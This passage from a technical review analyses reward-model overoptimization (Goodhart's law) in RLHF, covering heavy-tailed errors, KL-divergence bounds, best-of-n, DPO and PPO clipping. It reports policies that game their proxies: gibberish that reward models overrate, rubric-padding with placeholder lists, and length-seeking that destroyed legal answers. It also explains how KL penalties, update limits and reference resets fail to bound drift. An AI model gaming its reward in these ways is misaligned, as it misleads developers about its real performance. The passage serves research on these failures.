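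Optimizing the proxy can favor such a policy. A fixed KL budget limits how far a policy can shift toward better answers and more extreme errors combined, and when the error is heavy-tailed, shifting toward extreme errors raises proxy reward more. Kwa and colleagues therefore think true reward would probably end up near the reference level, though they have not proved this for a fixed budget.

A small KL divergence allows disastrous average harm only if the loss itself is heavy-tailed, in which case the theorem applies to the loss. Suppose the average loss per reply under the reference policy is worth only 0.002 good answers, but losses follow the same $t^{-2}$ pattern. The reference policy causes a loss worth more than a million good answers once in $10^{18}$ replies. Another policy could cause such losses 10 times in a million replies with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats from the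 reference policy, and its average loss per reply would be worth about 20 good answers. A small enough limit on KL divergence keeps the average harm tolerable if every disaster causes the same loss, but no limit above zero does so if the loss is heavy-tailed.

The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. An optimizer would move towards it only if the proxy gave those outcomes high rewards.

### Errors that are independent of true reward

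Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ and renormalizes. Grouping answers by their true reward $v$ gives

$$\pi^*(v) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\; e^{v/\beta}\; m(v), \qquad m(v) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[e^{X/\beta} \mid V = v\right]$$

If the error is independent of the true reward, $m(v)$ is the same for every $v$ and cancels. True reward then has exactly the distribution it would have if developers had optimized it directly with the same $\beta$, and the errors only add to the KL divergence. For example, if both are normal, with standard deviations of 2 for true reward and 1 for error, the best policy at 10 nats of KL divergence raises the proxy by 10 and the true reward by 8.

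In the favourable half of their results, Kwa and colleagues state that if errors are light-tailed and independent of a true reward that has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit. This requires tails that shrink faster than every exponential, which not all light tails do. If the error is exponential with mean 1, the objective has no maximum at $\beta = 1$ or below, because policies can keep raising the average error by more than the penalty increases. Before $\beta$ falls to 1, a normally distributed true reward with standard deviation 1 gains less than 1.

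### Errors that depend on true reward

Independence is a strong assumption. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a reward model's score into a true part and a spurious part and derives a similar extra factor, which depends on how the spurious part varies with true quality. It also gives an example in which training lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. Under the formula above, this can happen if large positive errors are concentrated among bad answers, because $m(v)$ is then largest where $v$ is low, and a smaller $\beta$ magnifies the difference. In the three-output example, the only answer with an error was the exploit, which also had the lowest true reward.

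Light tails do not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, so the proxy is unbiased. But the easiest way to get a very high proxy score is a large error, which occurs only when true reward is at most 1. As selection for the proxy gets stronger, true reward therefore approaches 1 and stops. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among answers with large errors, selection still favours those with higher true reward.)

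The outcome can be worse than the reference policy. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study best-of-n on problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose the reward model's scores are normal within each group, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. With a few draws, the best answer is usually right. With enough draws, the highest score almost always belongs to a wrong answer, and accuracy falls towards zero. Let $a$ be the gap between the two average scores and $b$ the gap between the two standard deviations. The number of draws at which the wrong answers catch up is roughly

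$$n^\star = e^{a^2/(2b^2)}$$

With means 1.5 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this is about 90 draws. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead of 1.5, the number rises to about 66 million. So a modest difference in spread, which developers could easily misjudge, determines whether the problem matters in practice.

Dependence between true reward and error can also be harmless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if the two are jointly normal, and true reward varies more than error, then true reward keeps rising with the proxy whatever their correlation. In this case average true reward is a linear function of the proxy score, so a proxy that works on ordinary behaviour also works at the extremes.

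### Regimes of Goodhart's law

In several of these results, optimizing means selecting only the cases whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens to true reward for several tail shapes. The table combines their results with those above.

| True reward | Error | Relation | True reward as selection gets stronger |
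|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Independent | Rises without limit |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Independent | Rises, then falls back to its original average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Independent | Rises without limit |
| Right or wrong | Normal | More spread among wrong answers | Falls to its minimum |
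| Exponential | Power law | Larger when true reward is low | Falls to its minimum |
| Negative, with no lower limit | Power law | Heaviest tail for the worst outcomes | Falls without limit |

When errors are independent of true reward, true reward never ends up below its original average. A very high proxy score must come from a high true reward, a large error or both, and usually comes from whichever has the heavier tail. If the error has the heavier tail, the score eventually carries no information about true reward as it rises. In the last three rows, however, a large error is evidence of a bad outcome.

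Only the last row of the table is a true catastrophe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the error the same mean and variance at every level of true reward and vary only the thickness of its tail, so checking the proxy's average error and spread would not reveal the problem. But true reward falls very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the threshold. It starts at an average of −1, and a threshold of a million would bring it only to around −3.

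A heavier tail is not always worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example (sixth row), true reward falls to its minimum faster when the error's tail is lighter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how much selection is safe. For a bounded true reward and a power-law error, they advise against selecting a smaller fraction than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward before selection. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, a KL divergence of only 2 nats. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

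In their simulation of a recommendation algorithm, the proxy underestimated how much a user's past viewing shapes later preferences, but it still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward. Of 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the one with the highest proxy score had a true reward of 986, while the highest true reward was 56,539. They treat this result as suggestive because it comes from one simple model with invented parameters.

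### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They used each to score 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor model of the output of any policy that people would deploy.

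Sampling reveals little about outcomes rarer than one in several thousand, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm developed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. Suppose a policy outputs this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence is $0.01 \times (\ln 0.01 + 1{,}340) \approx 13.35$ nats, and its average reward rises by $0.01 \times (2.24 - 0.33) \approx 0.019$. (The paper prints 0.0257, which does not match its formula.) That is a very small gain for 13 nats of divergence, so this sequence is not evidence of a heavy tail.

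Later attacks reached much higher scores. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a model to find meaningless text that a leading reward model scores highly. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and answers by GPT-5 averaged 17.5, while the gibberish averaged 33.6 with one version of the method and 43.8 with another. Nothing in the random samples suggested that such scores were possible. But a high score is a problem under a KL penalty only if the reference policy is likely enough to produce the text. If this gibberish were as improbable as the Starling sequence, a policy that gave it 1% of the time would again have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the reference policy, and would gain only about a quarter of a point over GPT-5's average. KL penalties are good at excluding gibberish, so fluent text that the reward model badly overrates is a more serious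 problem.

The evidence therefore suggests that current reward models have light tails on ordinary text. But Gao and colleagues found that optimizing reward models eventually lowers true reward, which would not happen if errors were light-tailed and independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true reward, though they allow that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails.

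To test the effect of heavy-tailed errors in training, Kwa and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model with a reward that included an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". They adjusted the KL penalty to aim for 0.5 nats. The proxy reward passed a billion, and the text filled up with "the". A policy that matched the theorem's construction would have looked normal nearly all the time, so this experiment shows a different failure from the theorem's, in which the reward outweighed the penalty.

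Zhang and colleagues made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping the signs. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so it would not have affected best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as training moved the policy away from the reference. Under penalties based on Rényi divergence of orders 2 to 10, it rose and mostly levelled off. Part of the difference may be that the Rényi penalties were stricter, because the team used the same penalty coefficient throughout and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL divergence.

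Zhang and colleagues also trained a policy on a reward model's unaltered scores, using the gibberish attack described above. The reward model read the policy's tokens with a different vocabulary, so it received gibberish even when the policy wrote ordinary text, and keeping the policy close to the reference policy did not prevent this. The scores developed a heavier upper tail under a KL penalty than under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4. A second reward model's scores for the same outputs rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but levelled off under the Rényi penalties.

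### Bounded rewards and stricter distances

The simplest fix is to clip every score, which limits both the proxy's range and the optimal policy's maximum ratio. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart as they define it. But the limit has to apply to each score. If developers instead apply a bounded function to the average reward, raising the average further soon adds almost nothing to the objective, and the optimizer does best by reducing the KL penalty towards zero with a policy like the one in the theorem.

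Clipping can also introduce errors. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one. Clipping the proxy removes the incentive to seek ever more extreme scores, but it doesn't limit the true loss, because an outcome that reaches the maximum score can still do any amount of harm.

A limit on a stricter distance than KL divergence bounds the average loss directly. The policy that added 20 to the average reward at a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats had a chi-squared divergence of about 100 and a maximum probability ratio of 10 million. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 bounds the average reward for a broad class of heavy tails, though the class excludes power laws. For the $t^{-2}$ tail, Hölder's inequality gives a bound at any order above 2. At order 3,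 a limit of 1 nat keeps the average below 4.9, compared with 2 under the reference policy. A cap on the maximum ratio bounds the average reward for any tail with a finite average, and best-of-n has such a cap. Best-of-100 raises the average under this power law to about 18, less than the theorem's policy reaches, even though its KL divergence is much larger, at about 3.6 nats.

The theorem's policies would also be hard to reach in practice, because training can reinforce only the outputs it samples, and the worked example relies on outputs that the reference policy produces once in a trillion tries. If training did sample one, a score of a million among scores of about 2 would be easy to spot in the logs. This protection weakens if an optimizer can identify high-scoring outputs without first sampling them.

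*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can determine the tail of the error in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal. It concludes that harm from strong optimization is a plausible default for general-purpose systems and that developers should limit optimization on principle. Not knowing the tail is a weak reason to assume that it is heavy, and developers can bound the proxy itself. But the argument is stronger when applied to the loss. Under the $t^{-2}$ power law, losses at least a million times the minimum contribute only a millionth of the reference policy's average loss. Developers could measure that average almost perfectly without seeing the losses that would dominate after optimization.

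## How true reward changes with distance in experiments

The bounds so far describe the worst policy within a given distance. Experiments can measure what ordinary optimization does within that distance, at least on average. Most follow a design by Gao and colleagues, who plotted true reward against KL divergence from the reference policy and found that true reward rises and then declines as the divergence grows.

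### The gold-reward design

Plotting such a curve takes many judgments of quality, and hiring people to make them is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. Its score, the *gold reward*, stands in for the true reward, and the optimizer has no access to it. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as the better answer. The team held back a tenth of the labels for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

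Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. The formulas that fitted the gold reward were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. This $\beta$ is not the coefficient of a KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Each formula peaks where its derivative is zero, and the whole gain is gone at the distance where the formula returns to zero.

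| Method | $d$ at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL divergence at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | 4 times that of the peak |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $e^2$, or about 7.4, times that of the peak |

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n (these constants are invented). Gold reward then peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws, and returns to zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million draws.

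For best-of-n, gold reward is at first proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, just as the sub-Gaussian ceiling derived earlier is. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right very close to the reference policy. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

The best-of-n formula fit data collected after it was chosen. The team chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), then extended the experiment to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats).

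Larger proxies did predictably better. For reinforcement learning, the same value of $\alpha$ worked for every proxy size, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the team could predict the peak gold reward for a given proxy size. More data also helped, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

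The formula also gives a prediction for developers who collect fresh labels as they go. If they cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model for each, every stage contributes $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the total is

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

Four stages would add about $1.39\,\beta d$ to the final gold reward, assuming that the constants stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. The team tested neither assumption. If both hold, repeatedly extending the validated distribution lets a policy move further before its gold reward peaks.

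### The same distance under different methods

The amount of optimization at a given KL divergence depends on the method. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step, and in experiments by Gao and colleagues, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no KL penalty. It therefore needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, and on that plot reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, and explained in a forum discussion of the paper that they had used it mostly because earlier work did.

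A developer can infer little about the safe distance for reinforcement learning from the safe distance for best-of-n, and overoptimization does not always begin at the same number of nats.

Their result on KL penalties is more awkward for the argument from distance. They trained policies with penalties of various strengths and found that, at a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy reward but didn't measurably improve gold reward. Its effect on gold reward was the same as stopping training early. On this evidence, a penalty can protect gold reward only by limiting how far the policy moves. The team warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to training settings, and the next section describes later tests.

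A gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment, but Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same rise and fall with human judges. They trained summarization policies under a range of KL penalties, with one policy ending 250 nats from the starting model, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with what people preferred. As in the gold-model experiments, reinforcement learning moved further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same proxy reward, though labellers judged the quality to be similar.

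Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-reward experiment with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion. To imitate disagreement between human labellers, they also ran versions with a quarter of the labels wrong. Overoptimization appeared again, and a KL penalty strong enough to prevent it without other measures also reduced performance considerably.

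They then trained five copies of the proxy from different random seeds and scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, the decline in true reward disappeared over the whole range they tested, up to 12,500 draws or about 8.4 nats. With reinforcement learning, it disappeared once they added a small KL penalty. The peak therefore depends on the proxy as much as on the distance, since the policy could move just as far without losing true reward when the proxy was more conservative.

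### Methods without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimization or DPO, starts from the formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

with $\beta$ once more the penalty coefficient. Every policy thus has an implicit reward, and DPO adjusts the policy until the answers people preferred have a higher implicit reward than the ones they rejected. It draws no new answers during training, so one might expect it to be safe from a search for the proxy's errors.

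Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found much the same curve. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with a loose constraint (low $\beta$) often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as their KL divergence increased. A smaller test with another model and dataset showed the same trend.

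Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the square root of KL divergence, fitted about as well, and that is the form of their best-of-n formula. The data support a curve that rises and then falls as $d$ grows, but they don't determine its exact form.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by noting that the training data don't determine how much probability a policy gives to answers that were never compared. Suppose the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring answer A to B and the other B to A, and no comparison involving a third answer, C. If A and B are equally likely under the reference policy, a policy that gives each of them half the time fits the data well. A policy that almost always gives C, and otherwise gives A and B equally often, fits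 just as well, because the training objective depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. Real datasets cover a tiny part of the possible answers, so much of the probability can shift to answers nobody compared. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data. True reward can therefore fall with distance even without any search for exploits.

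The smallest model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones at the same settings and overoptimized almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly mattered, but in these methods the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger proxy. The usual training statistics were not useful for predicting overoptimization. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences had little or no correlation with summary quality.

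### How much distance the data can support

None of this tells a developer how the right KL budget depends on the number of comparisons behind the proxy. Aouad and colleagues give an answer. The attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \ln M\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget and $M$ is the number of comparisons. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, extra distance brings no further gain, so the useful budget grows only with the logarithm of the data.

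They derive the law in a simplified world. There is a large collection of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. The reference policy chooses among the suitable answers without knowing their rewards, and the optimized policy can use the $M$ comparisons. Its average gain $\Delta$ then satisfies

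$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ is the square-root bound proved earlier. For the part with $M$, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the policy's expected reward from those is only average. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward suitable answer among those compared. At most about $2pM$ of them are suitable, and the highest of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

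To show that a policy can get close to this limit, they take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, that is enough for 774 answers. The results give a complete ranking, and the policy picks the highest-ranked suitable answer, or the highest-ranked in a random subset if the budget is too small for that. For large budgets and datasets the gain is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

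Taking the square root of $M$ only halves its logarithm, so the two expressions differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$. The same growth holds with noisy labels if there are enough of them to average out the noise.

If each answer suits one prompt in a hundred, then with 300,000 comparisons the data term in the upper bound is 8.7 nats and the gain is at most $4.2\sigma$. Ten times as many comparisons would add 2.3 nats, bringing the data term to 11.0, and raise the maximum gain by about an eighth, to $4.7\sigma$.

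To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron series as the gold model. A fixed 4-billion-parameter chat model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers paired the answers to each prompt, which gave 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n with each proxy, and recorded the highest average gold reward that any $n$ achieved.

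For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks ($R^2 = 0.992$), compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The fit was nearly as good for the larger proxies, with $R^2$ of 0.989 and 0.972, and when the team reweighted the same samples using the formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy instead of applying best-of-n. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, $R^2$ was between 0.947 and 0.963 for the proxies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

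There is therefore strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A line in $\ln M$ reached 0.990 for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy, but the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The number of prompts also rose from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons grew, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts.

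Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in step with $\ln(pM)$, arguing that a larger budget risks overoptimization. The experiment doesn't establish that budget, because the fits concern the height of the peak in true reward, not the distance at which the peak occurs. The theory doesn't predict a decline either, because in the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, and true reward levels off as the budget grows. True reward falls only if the proxy is worse than this, as real proxies are. The theory also treats answers as related only through $p$, whereas the proxies in the experiment had to score answers to new prompts and so must have learned features that many answers share.

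A budget that makes full use of the data may not protect against rare disasters. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million answers, then by the two-outcome calculation, a policy with a budget of 8.7 nats could cause it in up to about 68% of answers. More comparisons would raise the recommended budget, and with it this maximum.

### How far true reward falls

Under the fitted formulas, gold reward eventually drops below its starting point and keeps falling. Gao and colleagues describe this as an unbounded loss in the limit of optimization, but their measurements can't establish that. A best-of-n curve would return to its starting level within the 10 nats they tested only if it had peaked below 2.5 nats, or about 32 draws. Reaching 20 nats would take 1.3 billion draws per prompt. In practice, average gold reward also can't fall below the score of the worst answer.

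In recent training runs, true reward fell substantially but stayed well above zero. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model using rubrics, lists of criteria that a weaker language model checked off for each answer. A stronger model from another company served as the gold judge and graded the same answers. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell by 21.5 points from a peak of 67.5%. Late in training, the model filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied generic criteria such as good organization. These results are plotted against training steps rather than KL divergence, so they show the same rise and fall but not the KL divergence at which it occurs.

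In at least one clear case, true reward fell below its starting level. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of its answers to yes-or-no legal questions. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, despite a KL penalty. The main reason was that the proxy kept rewarding length beyond what would fit in the 256-token limit, so most answers ran out of space before the final line, which was supposed to contain "yes" or "no". The share of answers with a readable verdict fell from 90% to 10.9%.

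Whether this counts as a collapse depends on how the true reward treats a missing answer. The paper also uses a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On that scale the model fell only from 0.10 to about 0.035, because it was close to guessing at the start and made few wrong statements afterwards. The proxy was also much cruder than a trained reward model and had no term for correctness. The case shows that true performance can fall below its starting level despite a KL penalty, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens with better proxies.

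### What curves of average reward leave out

All these curves plot averages, and an average over a few hundred answers shows almost nothing about rare events. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated their models on 256 prompts, so they would probably have missed a disaster that occurred once in a thousand answers. Even if one had appeared, it would have counted as only one loss in the win rate. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) makes the related criticism that comparing average proxy and gold rewards misses disagreements among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most. It proposes comparing the whole distributions of the two rewards, but that wouldn't reveal disasters missing from the sample either.

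The gold model also makes mistakes. One of the sample prompts in Gao and colleagues' paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the selected answer was "A sponge", which is correct, and the gold model scored it 0.48. With 100 draws, the selected answer was a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it was a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Such errors may average out over many prompts, but not if the proxy and the gold model share them. Both are language models trained on similar judgments, and an answer that both overrate appears on the plot as an improvement. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias would only shift the gold curve up or down and could not make it fall while the proxy rises. A measured decline is therefore fairly good evidence of a real one, but a flat or rising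 gold curve is weaker evidence that true reward isn't falling.

The tasks were also short. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, and the answers in Aouad and colleagues' experiment had at most 1,024. Nothing a policy wrote in one answer affected the next prompt. An agent that works for hours can put itself in situations that the reference policy never reaches, so we can't predict how its true reward would change from a curve measured on single replies. Gao and colleagues say that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warn against extrapolating to models that could.

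The distance limit doesn't explain the gentle slope of these curves. Coste and colleagues plotted reinforcement learning runs out to 150 nats, and Stiennon and colleagues' furthest policy was at 250. A KL budget that large would let a policy cause a disaster every time, even if the disaster had a one-in-a-million chance under the starting policy. These policies produced nothing worse than bad text because their reward models overrated bad text, and because a summary of a Reddit post can't do much harm.

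## KL penalties and training steps as controls on distance

The argument from distance depends on a control that keeps the policy within a stated distance of the reference policy. Developers penalize distance, cap it, limit the size of each update or stop training early, but only a cap limits the total distance directly.

### Penalties and caps

A KL penalty still implies a ceiling on distance if the proxy reward is bounded. Any policy that does at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference policy must satisfy

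$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi r - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\, r}{\beta}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the ceiling on KL divergence is 20 nats. That is too high to rule out a disaster that has a one-in-a-million chance under the checked distribution, because it could become certain at 13.8 nats.

A hard cap limits the distance directly. In the three-output example, a cap of 0.09 nats would hold the exploit to at most 3.5% of answers whatever its score, whereas under a fixed $\beta$ a higher score could make it most of the answers. Developers can approximate a cap by adjusting $\beta$ during training to keep the measured divergence near a target. This can fail. When Kwa and colleagues aimed for 0.5 nats, a heavy-tailed bonus overwhelmed the penalty.

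Training code also uses sampled answers to estimate the divergence, so it can miss a rare change. Raising the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only 0.006 nats, and at the higher rate a batch of 256 answers would contain no disaster 77% of the time.

### Limits on each update

Many algorithms limit how far the policy moves in one update. Trust-region methods cap the KL divergence between the policies before and after it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for language models, uses *clipping*. For each token in a sampled answer, let $w$ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. Let $A$ be the *advantage*, which measures how much better the answer scored than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

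$$\min\big(wA,\; \mathrm{clip}(w,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set the two clipping limits at 0.2 and 0.3. Once the probability of a token in a good answer has risen by 30%, raising it further doesn't improve the training objective. It can still rise further, because updates for other tokens change the same weights. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes clipping as "meant to" limit the size of updates.

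Both kinds of limit compare the new policy with the latest one rather than the original reference. Suppose each update can move the policy by at most 0.01 nats, and the disaster starts with a probability of one in a million. One update can raise that probability to about 0.16%, two to 1.0%, five to 8.7% and twelve to just over 50%. The twelve moves add up to only 0.12 nats, but the final policy is 6.25 nats from the reference policy. A single cap of 0.12 nats from the reference policy would have kept the disaster's probability to about 1.4%. The sum understates the total distance because the KL divergence of a small move is roughly proportional to the square of its size, so the divergences of many short moves add up to much less than that of one long move.

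Limits on ratios compound across updates too. If no update can multiply a token's probability by more than 1.3, ten updates can multiply it by about 14, and 53 by more than a million. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, for which this bound exceeds $10^{136}$. Even one update can make a 100-token answer about 250 billion times as likely, if it raises each token's probability by 30%. A limit on the number of steps therefore gives no useful bound on distance by itself, and developers have to measure how far the policy moves in a given number of steps.

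### Resetting the reference policy

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out the effect on the optimum. Each round multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $k$ rounds

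$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimal policy for a single round with a penalty of $\beta/k$. In the three-output example, four rounds at $\beta = 0.2$ give the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.05$, with the exploit in 77.7% of answers. The fourth round moves the policy only 0.34 nats from that round's reference, but the policy ends 5.19 nats from the original reference. Developers who monitored only the distance from the current reference would miss most of the change. The same drift can happen without a deliberate reset if a model goes through several training stages, each with a penalty relative to the model at the start of that stage.

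In experiments, though, resets did better than this equivalence suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the gold judge. With resets, a one-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the dataset's own 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for a fixed reference and a tuned penalty. Resets also improved two of the other three models they tested. Lowering a fixed penalty instead produced similar proxy rewards but lower gold rewards. Gold reward therefore depended on the path training took as well as on the strength of the distance penalty.

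### When to stop training

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, so the problem of when to stop remains. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a proven stopping rule for tasks with finitely many states and actions.

The rule uses the policy's *occupancy measure*, which is how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by these frequencies. The true and proxy rewards can therefore be treated as directions in the space of occupancy measures, with an angle $\theta$ between them. This angle is measured using only the directions in which policies can differ, and it is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

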